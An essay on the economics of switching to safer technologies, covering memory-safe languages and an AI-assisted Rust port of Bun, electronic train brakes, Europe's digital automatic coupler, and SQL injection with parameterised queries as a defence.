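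Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices often also have to show that their compilers and checking tools are reliable. They have built up this evidence for C over decades and would have to do so again for a new language. Even where certification is not required, the necessary libraries and tools may not exist yet, according to CPO Magazine's *New CISA/NSA Joint Report Reiterates Call for Memory-Safe Languages*, an article on US government guidance from June 2025.

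Converting a program piece by piece spreads the work out but also adds to it. Wherever Rust code and C++ code exchange data, programmers need a binding, a piece of code that translates between the two. Most bindings take only a few lines, as Adobe's survey notes, but a large program may need many of them, and someone has to maintain them whenever the boundary between the languages changes. The two languages also use different build systems, the tools that assemble a program from its parts. A short component with many connections to the rest of the program can therefore be harder to convert than a much longer one with few.

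Watson and colleagues also point out that there is no agreed way to state how memory-safe a product is. A buyer who would pay more for safety therefore cannot easily require it in a contract without naming a particular technology, or check afterwards that the seller has met the requirement. The report proposes a standard that would let sellers meet the same requirement with Rust, special hardware or mathematical proof, at different levels of assurance. But Watson and colleagues do not want governments to rush, because they fear that forcing these technologies on products that are not ready for them would discredit the whole effort.

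### The value of waiting

Even a firm that would profit from a rewrite today may have good reason to wait for the cost to fall. It cannot recover what it spends on the rewrite, so if a cheaper method appears a year later, it will have overpaid.

Suppose a rewrite costs 100 and would save the firm 12 a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, those savings are worth 120, so rewriting today makes a profit of 20. Now suppose there is an even chance that a translation tool will appear next year and cut the cost to 20. If the firm waits, its profit a year from now will be either 100 or 20. The average is 60, which is worth about 55 today, so waiting is much better than rewriting now.

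A far smaller chance of the tool, even 3%, would justify waiting a year, because delaying a profit of 20 by that long costs this firm less than 2. The same reasoning applies the following year. If the chance is 5% every year, the firm does best to keep waiting until the tool arrives, which would take 20 years on average. Its customers would be using the vulnerable program all that time. Watson and colleagues identify this belief in a cheaper future method as a threat to adoption that could prolong the exposure by decades or put off the switch forever.

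It has also been unclear which language to switch to. Adobe's survey considered Rust, Apple's Swift, an extended C++ called Circle, Google's Carbon and a safer version of standard C++. Carbon still had no compiler after at least four years of work. A company had a reason not to pay for conversion to Rust if it expected one of the alternatives to make conversion from C++ painless.

### Writing only the new code safely

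A firm gains little by waiting to use Rust for new code. It has to pay for writing that code in any language, so choosing Rust adds only the cost of training, tools and bindings.

This is also where a safe language does the most good, for reasons that Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) sets out. People find and fix vulnerabilities as time passes, so code that nobody changes becomes safer with age. If each vulnerability has the same chance of discovery in any year, the number left after t years is

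V(t) = V(0) × e^(−t/λ)

where λ is the average time a vulnerability survives. For Android and the Chromium browser λ is about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. A wider study of open-source software gives a ratio of 3.4, which corresponds to a λ of about four years.

We can estimate how this changes the calculation by assuming that each million lines of new C++ adds 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, as Vander Stoep's figure suggests, and using DARPA's price for rewriting.

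| | Write a million new lines in Rust instead of C++ | Rewrite a million five-year-old lines in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities avoided | about 1,000 | about 135 to 295 |
| Extra cost | training, tools, bindings | the same, plus up to $1 billion |

Google ran a simulation in which a program doubles in size every six years and its developers take ten years to move new work into safe languages. By the end, the program contained more unsafe code than at the start but far fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities, because most of the unsafe code was old by then. Android has followed a similar course. Memory errors made up 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and, by Vander Stoep's count, under 20% in 2025, although in 2024 most of the code was still in unsafe languages. The new languages may not explain the whole decline, since Google was also making its C++ safer during those years.

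The argument is weaker for products that never receive updates, including many routers, industrial controllers and other devices. Old code improves only if somebody repairs it, and in these products an old vulnerability becomes more dangerous once its details are public. The estimates of λ are also based only on vulnerabilities that people have found. If better search tools turn up flaws that went unnoticed for twenty years, old code will look less safe than the formula implies, and rewriting it will be worth more.

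Switching costs are a poor reason to write new code in C++, unless that code is closely tied to older C++ code, but a much better reason to leave a large, well-maintained older program alone. Google's Android developers took about six years to start adding more Rust than C++, which is not slow by the standard of Mansfield's industrial firms. Watson and colleagues expect the change to take far longer across the whole industry, with nearly all newly deployed security-critical systems becoming memory-safe between 2028 and 2037, and nearly all other new systems between 2038 and 2047.

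### Partial fixes and a safer C++

An organisation can also make its existing C++ safer without translating it into another language. Watson and colleagues report that Google turned on bounds checks in the C++ standard library, which provides ready-made lists and other data structures, and that the slowdown was under 1%. These checks stop buffer overflows much as Rust does, but they don't prevent use-after-free errors, and they cover only code that uses the library.

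CHERI is a hardware design that lets processors detect many memory errors in existing C and C++ programs, usually with little or no change to the code. But customers need new chips to use it, and chipmakers have little reason to produce them before customers ask.

A cheap partial fix makes a full switch less attractive. Suppose rewriting its code in a memory-safe language would spare a firm harm worth 20, and bounds checks would remove half of that harm for a cost of 1. The firm should add the checks. After that, the rewrite would prevent only 10 in harm but cost just as much. Partial fixes may therefore delay a full switch, though users are safer in the meantime than if the firm had done nothing.

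Owners of C++ programs would ideally have a memory-safe version of C++ itself. That decision rests with the language's international standards committee, which has hundreds of members from dozens of national bodies and works by consensus. The Rust Foundation, a non-profit that supports Rust, spent 2025 working with the committee on a proposal and found strong early agreement that C++ should become memory-safe. But the committee issues a new standard only every three years, so the earliest date was 2029, and the Foundation thought several cycles more likely. After attending a committee meeting in Croydon, the Foundation shifted its main effort to making the current versions of Rust and C++ work together better.

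### The request for roadmaps

American agencies have pressed for the change without requiring it. In October 2024 CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and the FBI called it dangerous for makers of critical-infrastructure software written in unsafe languages to have no published memory-safety roadmap by January 1, 2026. A roadmap is a plan for removing memory errors, beginning with the most exposed parts of a product. The revised version, CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), asked for the roadmaps by the end of 2025, exempted products whose support would end before 2030, and noted that the guidance was not binding. It suggested starting with new components and then moving to parts of the riskiest old ones, which is the order that Google's analysis supports. CISA and the National Security Agency issued a further guide in June 2025, and CISA's *New Guidance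 Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) described safe languages as the most comprehensive protection against this class of flaw.

The deadline passed, and there seems to be no official count of the roadmaps that companies published. The best available account is *CISA Secure by Design*, a set of personal notes from May 2026 by a programmer, tamnd, who found compliance inconsistent and no official check on it. Several companies, including Cloudflare and Fortinet, had mentioned roadmaps in progress reports. Even a full count would reveal little about the code, because a company can publish a roadmap without following it, which would be nominal adoption.

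Federal pressure also weakened. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a broader rule that required suppliers to vouch for their own secure software development practices. The office considered the process unproven and burdensome, according to Mondaq's *OMB rescinds secure software development mandate*. CISA was still recovering from major staff cuts in October (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). The two officials who once led its campaign for safer software design no longer work there, and in November they launched their own organisation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). The agency was nonetheless still urging software makers in September to remove recurring weaknesses at the source (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*).

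### Whether AI removes the cost

If software could translate old code reliably, K and T would both shrink. DARPA's TRACTOR programme, short for "Translating All C to Rust", is working on this. According to MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025), the programme is developing AI translation tools, and researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory are testing the results for use in defence systems, which contain billions of lines of C and C++. In February 2025, Watson and colleagues thought it entirely unclear when, or whether, such research would succeed.

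Fifteen months later, one engineer used AI to translate a large commercial program in 11 days. The program, Bun, runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the AI model he used, so he was not a neutral judge. But Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, examined Anthropic's widely used coding tool in July and confirmed that it was running the Rust version of Bun.

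Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model, Claude, how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust. He tried the method on 3 files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. The copies then fixed the compiler errors, followed by the failures in Bun's own tests, until every test passed on every platform.

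The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If each cost $300,000, the work would have cost $1.70 a line, nearly 600 times less than the DARPA figure. His estimate looks optimistic, since each engineer would have had to convert more than 700 lines every working day. DARPA's figure may suit military software better than a program like Bun. By either estimate, the AI port was much cheaper.

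The saving in T may have mattered more. A manual rewrite would have meant a year without new features, bug fixes or security fixes, and Sumner says the team would never have done it. The new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one and runs 2–5% faster. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Switching costs had blocked this dominant improvement, and the team made it once those costs fell.

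Waiting had therefore been right for Bun's team, although its users put up with crashes and memory leaks in the meantime. Cheap translation also weakens the case for waiting longer, because a firm that has spent $165,000 cannot lose much if next year's tool costs less. The choice is easier to reverse, too, since Bun could leave Rust as quickly as it adopted it. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that programming languages increasingly no longer lock projects in.

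Other firms may not get the same price or access. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* mentions that American export controls made the model unavailable for a time after the port. Bun was also an unusually good candidate for porting. Its tests make over a million checks, and because the team had written them in TypeScript, they worked on the Rust version without translation. Many old C programs have far fewer tests, and the people who understood the programs may have retired.

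The new version passed every test, but Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and stopped working. The team has since fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig program ran a necessary step inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Rust leaves that kind of assertion out of the finished product, so the step still ran in the developers' test builds but not for users.

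Successful compilation also doesn't prove that a translated program is memory-safe. In one file, the translated code asked a C library to close a connection. The library would do this a moment later, but Rust freed the memory immediately, so the library would have been left using freed memory. The compiler didn't detect the problem. The copies of Claude reviewing the code caught it before the merge, but they were the same model that wrote the code, so they may miss some of the same errors. Sumner could read only part of the change, which added a million lines.

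About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust are in unsafe blocks, most of them single lines that deal with C or C++. Bun also still depends on a JavaScript engine and other large components written in C and C++, which Rust's compiler cannot check. Since the merge, the team has put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review. It also fuzzes the code continuously, feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, which has led to about 15 fixes.

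Rust's run-time checks have already caught one error inherited from the Zig code. The error could write one position past the end of a list, and the team had switched off Zig's bounds checks on Mac and Linux for speed. A change made during the port allowed large real projects to trigger the error, and when they did, the Rust version stopped instead of overwriting whatever came next in memory. A crash like that in a command-line tool leads to a bug report, but in a pacemaker or a flight-control computer, stopping can be as dangerous as the original error. Engineers translating such a program would also have to decide what it should do after a failed check.

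## Gains that require others to switch too: train brakes and couplers

Bun's team could move to Rust without asking anyone else to switch. Railways that exchange wagons have less freedom, because a new brake or coupler may be little use until the other wagons in the train have it too.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a coordination failure, that a railway loses 40 by switching alone but gains 30 if the others switch too. For two railways, North and South, the net gains are:

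| | South switches | South stays |
|---|---|---|
| North switches | North +30, South +30 | North −40, South 0 |
| North stays | North 0, South −40 | North 0, South 0 |

Each railway does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Both switching and both staying are therefore stable outcomes, and the two railways can remain at zero although both would prefer 30. North should switch only if it thinks the chance that South will switch is above four in seven, or 57%.

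The economists Farrell and Saloner (1985) found in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that an industry never gets stuck like this if firms have identical preferences and complete information. The table suggests why. If North switches first, South must choose between 30 and 0, so it follows. North can predict this, so it is willing to go first.

That reasoning can fail when information is incomplete. If North sees an even chance that South has no use for the new method and will not follow, North expects to lose 5 by going first, because it would gain 30 if South followed and lose 40 if South did not. South may be making the same calculation about North, so neither moves even though both would gain. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia.

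A government could end such a standoff by promising slightly more than 40 to any railway that ended up switching alone. Both railways would then switch, and the government would owe nothing. But this works only because both railways profit once both have switched.

A large installed base makes the problem worse. Farrell and Saloner (1986) argue in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that when the change has to be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility. An industry may also switch too readily if the firms that move first ignore the losses of owners left with stranded old equipment. Shared scoring rules, such as the benchmarks for AI models, can create a similar problem, but on a freight train the incompatibility is physical and easier to trace.

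### Air brakes and electronic brakes

American freight trains brake with compressed air. A pipe runs the length of the train, and each car (wagon) stores air in its own reservoir. To brake, the driver lowers the pressure in the pipe. The drop causes the first car's stored air to press the brake shoes against the wheels. The car also vents some air from the pipe, which passes the signal to the next car. *Train Braking* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, puts the speed of this signal slightly below that of sound, so it takes about five seconds to reach the end of a mile-long train. Meanwhile, the rear cars push into the slowing front cars, which can make the train buckle. The driver also can't ease the brakes slightly, but has to release them fully and let the reservoirs refill.

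Electronically controlled pneumatic (ECP) brakes still use air to press the shoes against the wheels, but the signal travels through an electric cable, so every car brakes at once. The air pipe keeps refilling the reservoirs during braking, the driver can ease off gradually, and the system shows which car has a faulty brake. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton studied ECP brakes for the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator. Its report, *ECP Brake System for Freight Service* (2006), estimated that stopping distances would fall by about 40% for lighter or shorter trains and by 60–70% for heavy coal trains. It also predicted that railways would use less fuel, wear out fewer wheels, spend less time on inspections and fit more trains onto busy lines.

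### Mixed trains

These gains require nearly all the cars in a train to have ECP brakes. North American railways pass cars to one another and repeatedly re-sort them, so most owners cannot control which cars theirs will travel with. Booz Allen Hamilton cites a brake-maker's estimate that even if 99% of cars were converted, a randomly assembled 100-car train would have ECP brakes on every car only 37% of the time.

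That figure overstates the difficulty, because regulators could allow a few exceptions. Booz Allen Hamilton suggest letting perhaps 15% of a train's cars have the other kind of brake. The difference is large:

| Share of all cars converted | Chance that all 100 cars have ECP | Chance that at least 85 do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | practically none | practically none |
| 80% | practically none | 13% |
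| 90% | 1 in 38,000 | 96% |
| 99% | 37% | practically certain |

Even with the allowance, an owner who converted early would see almost no benefit in mixed traffic until about four-fifths of the fleet had converted. An "overlay" system lets a car work with either kind of brake, so owners who convert early can still use their cars, although they waste money. Locomotives need converting too, and some American trials ended early because the railways could not keep their few ECP locomotives available for the ECP cars.

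Converting the whole fleet of 29,000 locomotives and 1.4 million cars would have cost about $6.8 billion, more than the largest railways' combined capital spending in a year. Private owners supplied over half the cars, but most of the gains would have gone to the railways. A leasing company does not save any fuel when its cars brake better, so it would lose money by converting even if everybody else converted. This is an externality, which better coordination alone would not solve. Booz Allen Hamilton therefore wanted railways to share the gains by helping to pay for conversion or offering better rates to owners who converted.

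Conversion could have started with the coal trains from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming. Their cars stay together as they shuttle between mines and power stations, so owners could convert them without waiting for the rest of the fleet. These trains used less than 6% of the country's freight cars but carried 21% of its rail freight, measured in ton-miles. Converting them would have cost an estimated $432 million and saved about $136 million a year. Even under a more cautious estimate, the savings would have covered the cost in four years. Only a few railways, power companies and leasing firms had to agree. If coordination across the whole fleet had been the only obstacle, they should have converted these trains soon after the estimates came out.

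### Disputed benefits

In October 2008, the FRA tried to encourage conversion with a rule that let trains with ECP brakes run 3,500 miles between brake inspections, compared with 1,000 or 1,500 for other trains. The agency expected costs of $1.7 billion and benefits of $9.7 billion, including savings on fuel and wheels, fewer accidents and faster traffic, according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2008). The rule was voluntary, so railways that doubted the estimate could ignore it. By June 2016, four of the five large railways that had tried ECP brakes had stopped using them. Use was shrinking, unlike among the industrial firms Mansfield studied, where eight years of slow growth would not have been unusual.

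By then the government had tried compulsion. Several oil trains had crashed, including one that killed 47 people at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. In May 2015 the Department of Transportation (DOT) required ECP brakes on trains with at least 70 loaded tank cars of flammable liquid if they travelled faster than 30 miles an hour. The deadline was 2021 for crude oil and 2023 for ethanol. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body, appealed against the rule, and others sued. DOT and the AAR disagreed widely about the cost over 20 years:

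| | DOT | AAR |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotives to equip | about 2,500 | 20,000 |
| Tank cars to equip | about 60,000 | 133,000 |
| Cost of locomotives | $80 million | $1,766 million |
| Cost of tank cars | $373 million | $1,037 million |
| Cost of training | $40 million | $239 million |
| Total | $493 million | $3,042 million |

Locomotives account for two-thirds of the gap, mainly because DOT and the AAR disagreed about whether railways could reserve a small group of locomotives for these trains. DOT thought they could. The AAR replied that railways move locomotives around their whole networks and would therefore have to convert most of them. Six of the eight experts who discussed the question with GAO thought a dedicated fleet was possible.

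DOT estimated business benefits of $254 million, about half of its cost estimate, so the rule needed at least $239 million in safety benefits to be worthwhile. But shippers and leasing companies own most tank cars and would have paid most of the $373 million. On DOT's figures, railways would have paid only about $120 million and received most of the $254 million, so a railway that believed those figures had good reason to welcome the rule. The railways may have objected to any mandate, but their opposition suggests that they expected the brakes to perform badly.

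Their main complaint was reliability. AAR's *Electronically Controlled Pneumatic (ECP) Brakes* (2023) describes frequent failures and slow repairs, with stranded trains blocking the track for others. One railway told GAO that failures on ECP trains caused average delays of about seven hours, compared with less than two on ordinary trains. GAO did not verify this, and only two of the five railways that had used the brakes supplied extensive reliability data. Some railways were allowed to run ECP trains further between inspections if they reported the results, but FRA officials said they never received any data.

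DOT's evidence was also weak. It cut its estimate of fuel savings from 5% to 2.5% after recognising that a Canadian railway had achieved its 5.4% saving on favourable terrain. Another railway's data showed no statistically significant saving. GAO concluded that DOT had based its estimates of business benefits on limited data and had not always acknowledged the uncertainty. DOT rejected GAO's recommendations. Because the railways kept much of their experience to themselves, other possible adopters had to guess at the gains, and not knowing the gains can produce excess inertia.

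The two sides also measured safety differently. In DOT's simulations, 19.7% fewer tank cars punctured in a derailment than with distributed power, in which extra locomotives, usually at the rear, receive the brake signal by radio. The AAR's researchers found that 1.2 to 1.6 fewer cars would derail in a 100-car train, which the AAR does not consider meaningful. These results may be closer than they sound, since keeping 1.6 cars from derailing is a 20% reduction if eight would otherwise derail, though only 8% if 20 would.

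Congress ordered a review. According to the Association of American Railroads, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine called the Department of Transportation's case for electronically controlled pneumatic brakes over other technologies "incomplete and unconvincing" in 2017, and the government repealed the mandate for these brakes in September 2018 because it expected costs to exceed benefits.

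### How much was coordination failure

The need for coordination was probably enough to keep ECP brakes out of general freight. Even if the FRA's 2008 estimate was right, the first owners to convert would have gained very little. Experience abroad supports this explanation. South Africa's Transnet had converted all its coal trains by 2009, and some Australian railways have used ECP brakes on coal or iron-ore trains since as early as 2005. Many of these trains run between a mine and a port without being split up, so an operator that converts a whole train gets the full benefit.

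The need for coordination explains much less about U.S. trains whose cars could all be converted together. Several U.S. railways ran trains fully equipped with electronically controlled pneumatic (ECP) brakes and then stopped using them. These railways already had distributed power and end-of-train radio devices, which speed up braking without any change to the cars. These partial fixes reduced the gain from full conversion, much as bounds checks in C++ reduce the gain from switching to a memory-safe language. A better explanation is that the remaining benefit was in doubt and was split unevenly between railways and car owners.

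Partial conversion may itself have caused some of the poor reliability. Operators in Australia and an expert in South Africa told GAO that ECP brakes were more reliable than ordinary ones. Some railways in those countries use a stand-alone system, whereas American cars would need overlays while the fleet was mixed. An Australian operator and a South African expert said that overlays fail more often because they have more parts. Repairs may also take longer when few trains have the new brakes, because few yards will have the parts or trained staff. ECP brakes are probably a dominant improvement on closed mining routes, but their advantage in general American freight is unproven, and nobody has shown that even a fully converted network would come close to the FRA's forecast.

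### Europe's screw coupler

Europe's freight railways have a clearer coordination problem, because their old and new couplers do not fit together. To join two wagons today, a worker steps between them, lifts a heavy link over a hook, tightens it with a screw and connects the air hose. The digital automatic coupler (DAC) would join the wagons on contact and connect the air, electric power and data lines. The largest gains depend on further automation, such as an automatic brake test, which the power and data lines would make possible.

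An owner who converted alone would have a wagon that could not join an ordinary train. More than half of European rail freight crosses a border, and up to 70% of wagons will eventually run together, directly or indirectly, according to *Summary on draft DAC deployment funding/financing mechanisms* (de la Haye, 2024), a paper for the European programme planning the change. Planners therefore wanted a "big bang", in which all wagons in mixed traffic would convert within a short period. Wagons that always run in separate trains could convert at other times.

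A short changeover needs a lot of preparation. *DAC Migration Roadmap Review III* (Engelmann, 2026) describes an approach in which workshops would prepare wagons for the electronic parts in advance, then fit those parts in 15–30 minutes per wagon during the changeover. At half an hour each, Europe's 450,000 wagons would take 225,000 hours, or about 20 eight-hour days for 1,400 crews. But Engelmann now questions whether changing everything over at once is feasible. Planners still do not know how many vehicles they can convert or how much traffic they can keep separate.

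### What hybrid couplers solve

Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, list four ways to make products work together: adopters can choose independently, negotiate a standard, follow a leader or use converters. The European plan relies partly on a converter, the hybrid coupler, which lets a locomotive pull either screw-coupled or DAC wagons. This would avoid the kind of shortage of suitable locomotives that cut short some of the American brake trials.

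Hybrid couplers on locomotives cannot connect two wagons that have different couplers. The project to run the first commercial DAC trains also plans two adapter wagons, according to 2025 board minutes from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership. These wagons presumably have a different coupler at each end, but a yard could not put one between every mismatched pair.

About 17,000 locomotives would need hybrid couplers, and most types that researchers have examined seem to have problems such as excess weight or an unsuitable frame. Locomotive makers hold the detailed data needed to solve these problems but have largely declined to provide it. They cite the "lack of a business case", because nobody is paying for their engineers' time. Engelmann's programme proposed a European locomotive summit and then a task force, but its members preferred to work through existing groups. Meanwhile,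 engineers are fitting a DAC system to one Stadler locomotive, according to *Hybrid Coupler Integration* (Europe's Rail, 2026). *Rail4Climate* (APA-OTS, 2026) reports that Austria is funding research on converting existing locomotives.

### Who would pay for the new couplers

De la Haye estimates the cost at €13 billion at 2021 prices, or about €28,000 per vehicle, and expects inflation to add €2 billion. Over 30 years, society would gain between €1.50 and €2.00 for each euro spent, counting the freight that moves from road to rail and the lower emissions. The industry would not recover its money even in ten years. Wagons account for most of the cost, so wagon owners would pay much of it, while the companies that run the trains would save on manual work.

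Unlike the railways North and South, which both profit if both switch, European firms would still lose money over the first ten years even if all of them converted. A promise to compensate lone switchers would therefore not be enough, and governments would actually have to spend money. In the simplest scheme that de la Haye describes, public funds cover about 90% of the cost, nearly €12 billion. An earlier investment study found no outside investor willing to commit equity.

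Funding so far is for trials. The plan in 2024 was to run up to 100 pioneer trains from the end of 2026, at a cost of €200 million. The project that won EU funding has seven trains across nine countries, and Engelmann expects them to run between 2027 and 2029. Czechia, Poland and Slovakia withdrew from the pioneer trains over funding, according to RAILTARGET, a rail news site. Germany has spent €30 million on a six-year trial that ended in June. Railway News' *DAC4EU Consortium Completes EUR 30M DAC Project in Germany* (2026) describes the trial as having validated the technology. In September Germany added almost €36 million for further testing, according to Bahnblogstelle's *Bund fördert Pionierzüge mit digitaler Kupplung im Güterverkehr* (2026). The two German sums together equal about 0.5% of the estimated cost of full conversion.

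*Summary on EDDP programme, risk and interface management III* (Engelmann, 2026) describes the programme's economic work as mostly paused until the pioneer trains have produced data on costs and benefits. The German government sees potential in the coupler, but the benefits are still so uncertain that in August it would not name a specific rate of savings (Bahnblogstelle, *Bundesregierung sieht Potenzial durch DAK*, 2026).

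It is reasonable to wait for evidence before spending €13 billion that cannot be recovered, but a trial of seven trains can provide only some of that evidence. Planners can learn whether the couplers survive winter and how long a brake test takes, but not how a large yard would perform if every wagon in it had the new coupler. De la Haye expects the main effect on productivity to come from converting the whole European network, so judging the trial by its direct savings alone may understate the coupler's value.

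### The American law of 1893

The United States changed both its couplers and its brakes at the end of the nineteenth century. Before that, workers joined most freight cars with a link and pin, often standing between moving cars to guide the link into place, and brakemen walked along the roofs to turn a hand brake on each car. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required railways in interstate traffic to use couplers that joined on impact and to equip enough cars in each train with power brakes that the driver could control its speed without brakemen. Railways had until 1898 to comply, and regulators later extended the deadline into 1900.

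Old and new equipment could work together during those years. Many automatic couplers had a slot and a hole for the old link and pin, so converted cars could still be coupled to unconverted ones. Railways could also put air-braked cars at the front of a train and hand-braked cars behind them, which gave the driver some control before the whole train was converted. Adding an ECP car to a conventional train brings no such partial gain, and a DAC wagon cannot join a screw-coupled train without an adapter.

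The Act also made delay costly. A railway that had equipped enough of its own cars could refuse connecting lines' cars that lacked compatible brakes. In the two-railway example, South could no longer count on a payoff of 0 by not converting, because it might lose its traffic with North. And because the deadline applied to every interstate railway, each could expect the others to convert. The 2015 ECP mandate covered only certain oil and ethanol trains, so owners of other cars had no such assurance.

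The railways' own engineering association had settled on one type of coupler in 1887, so Congress did not have to choose a design. Railways also owned most of their freight cars, so the companies that paid for better brakes could benefit by running longer and faster trains. They faced no competition from lorries while they paid for the change. With a European deadline, each wagon owner could likewise be confident that the others would convert, but the deadline would not fund the €13 billion cost, and railways that raised their prices to cover it could lose freight to the roads.

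## Safety that buyers cannot see: database queries and passkeys

A railway can watch a new coupler join two wagons before buying thousands more, but a company buying accounting software cannot easily test how well it will resist an attacker. The company therefore has little reason to pay extra for the maker's promise of security.

Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) retells George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer choosing at random might offer the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so only lemons remain, and the price falls to about $1,000.

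Software makers, unlike the car owners, choose how good their product is. Suppose securing a program costs the maker 10 per copy and saves the buyer 30 in expected losses from attacks. Buyers who could recognise the secure version would pay up to 30 more for it, so securing the program would be profitable. If they can't recognise it, both versions sell at the same price, and any maker can save 10 per copy by leaving the program unsecured. Anderson and Moore add that makers often don't know how secure their own software is, so even an honest maker may have no convincing evidence to offer.

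Better information would not be enough if most of the loss fell on other people. Suppose 25 of the 30 falls on the buyer's customers, whose personal data the attacker steals. Even a perfectly informed buyer would then pay only 5 more for the secure version, less than the maker's cost of 10. Anderson and Moore cite the economist Hal Varian, who observed in 2000 that people might spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk, but not to stop it from using their computer to attack somebody else's website.

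The two problems need different remedies. A trustworthy security rating would help buyers who bear the losses themselves. If the losses fall on strangers, the rating has to be combined with a way to make the buyer or the maker pay for them, such as legal duties on software makers.

A trustworthy rating is hard to produce. Anderson and Moore discuss an open market in newly discovered flaws, where a high price for a product's flaws would indicate that the product is hard to break into. Two firms were already buying flaws in 2006, but they did not publish their prices, and such a firm could profit by leaking flaws to harm people who had not subscribed to its warnings. Insurers could also put a price on security, but one flaw can affect thousands of customers at once, so insurers have to charge more, and fewer firms buy cover.

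Companies spend heavily on security, but much of that money goes to extra products that protect flawed software. Watson and colleagues see this large after-market industry as a symptom of the market failure, because it makes its money from flaws the original makers could have prevented.

### How typed text becomes a command

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most business databases. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by email address, and the programmer builds the command by joining pieces of text:

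```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + typed + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

If a customer types an ordinary address, the database returns that customer's orders. But an attacker can type `x' OR '1'='1` into the same box, and the database then receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

In this attack, called SQL injection, the quotation mark after the x ends the address early, so the database treats the rest of the text as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every row matches, and the attacker sees everybody's orders.

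A parameterised query prevents it by putting a placeholder in the command and sending the typed text separately:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", [typed])
```

The database now looks for a customer whose address is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. *Prepared Statements*, a page in the manual for the programming language PHP, explains that the server parses the command before it uses the value, so the value cannot change the command. Programmers can get the same protection by formatting every value correctly themselves, but they are more likely to make a mistake that way.

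The safe version takes no more code than the unsafe one, so using it in new programs takes almost no extra effort. Converting old code takes more, as it does with memory-safe languages. A placeholder also cannot stand for the name of a table or column. If visitors can choose which column to sort by, the programmer still has to assemble part of the command from text, ideally by picking the column name from a fixed list.

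### When parameterised queries are faster

Before running a command, a database has to parse it and choose a plan, such as searching an index or reading the whole table. Programs usually send parameterised queries as prepared statements, which let the database reuse some of this work when the command runs again. *Prepared Statements*, in the MySQL database manual, lists both protection from SQL injection and less parsing as benefits.

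According to *PREPARE*, a manual page for the PostgreSQL database, prepared statements save the most time when one session runs many similar statements that are complicated to plan. If preparing a query takes one millisecond and running it takes another, reusing the preparation a thousand times almost halves the total time, but the saving is only about 1% if running the query takes 100 milliseconds. PostgreSQL discards prepared statements when a session ends, so a program that opens a new session for each visitor gains little.

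In an old test, the database company Percona measured 2,290 queries a second with prepared statements and 2,000 without, a gain of about 14%. But MySQL could answer 4,470 a second when it reused stored results from identical earlier queries, which it could not do with prepared statements at that time. A site that repeated the same few queries could therefore have become slower by switching to prepared statements.

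Prepared statements can also be slower for a query that runs only once, because the program contacts the database once to prepare the statement and again to run it. Reusing a plan can slow a query down when the best plan depends on the value being searched for. If 99% of a shop's orders have shipped and 1% are pending, for example, an index is the quickest way to find the pending orders, but reading the whole table is quicker for the shipped ones. PostgreSQL therefore makes a fresh plan for each of the first five runs. It then switches to a general plan only if it estimates that this would take not much more work than the average for those five plans.

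Parameterised queries therefore improve both safety and speed for commands that a program repeats often, and they make most other commands safer with little overhead. But only the shop's engineers are likely to notice even a 14% gain. Its customers would not notice a saving of a fraction of a millisecond, or know which kind of query the site used.

### How common the flaw remains

SQL injection ranked second in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), published by MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues software flaws. It ranked third a year earlier. It has appeared on MITRE's lists since 2009, as Joe (2025) noted in a mailing-list post.

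MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the Top 25 ranking draws on 39,080 public vulnerability records, and that the number involving SQL injection rose by almost 1,000 in a year. Part of the rise may come from better labelling, since the share of records in which the publisher named the type of weakness grew from 53% to 67%. By late September 2026, the public database behind GCVE's *CWE-89* listed 29,746 SQL injection vulnerabilities from all years.

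These counts also depend on where people look. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that two companies specialising in the security of WordPress plugins (website add-ons) have become leading sources of new records. A flaw in a company's own private website usually gets no public record.

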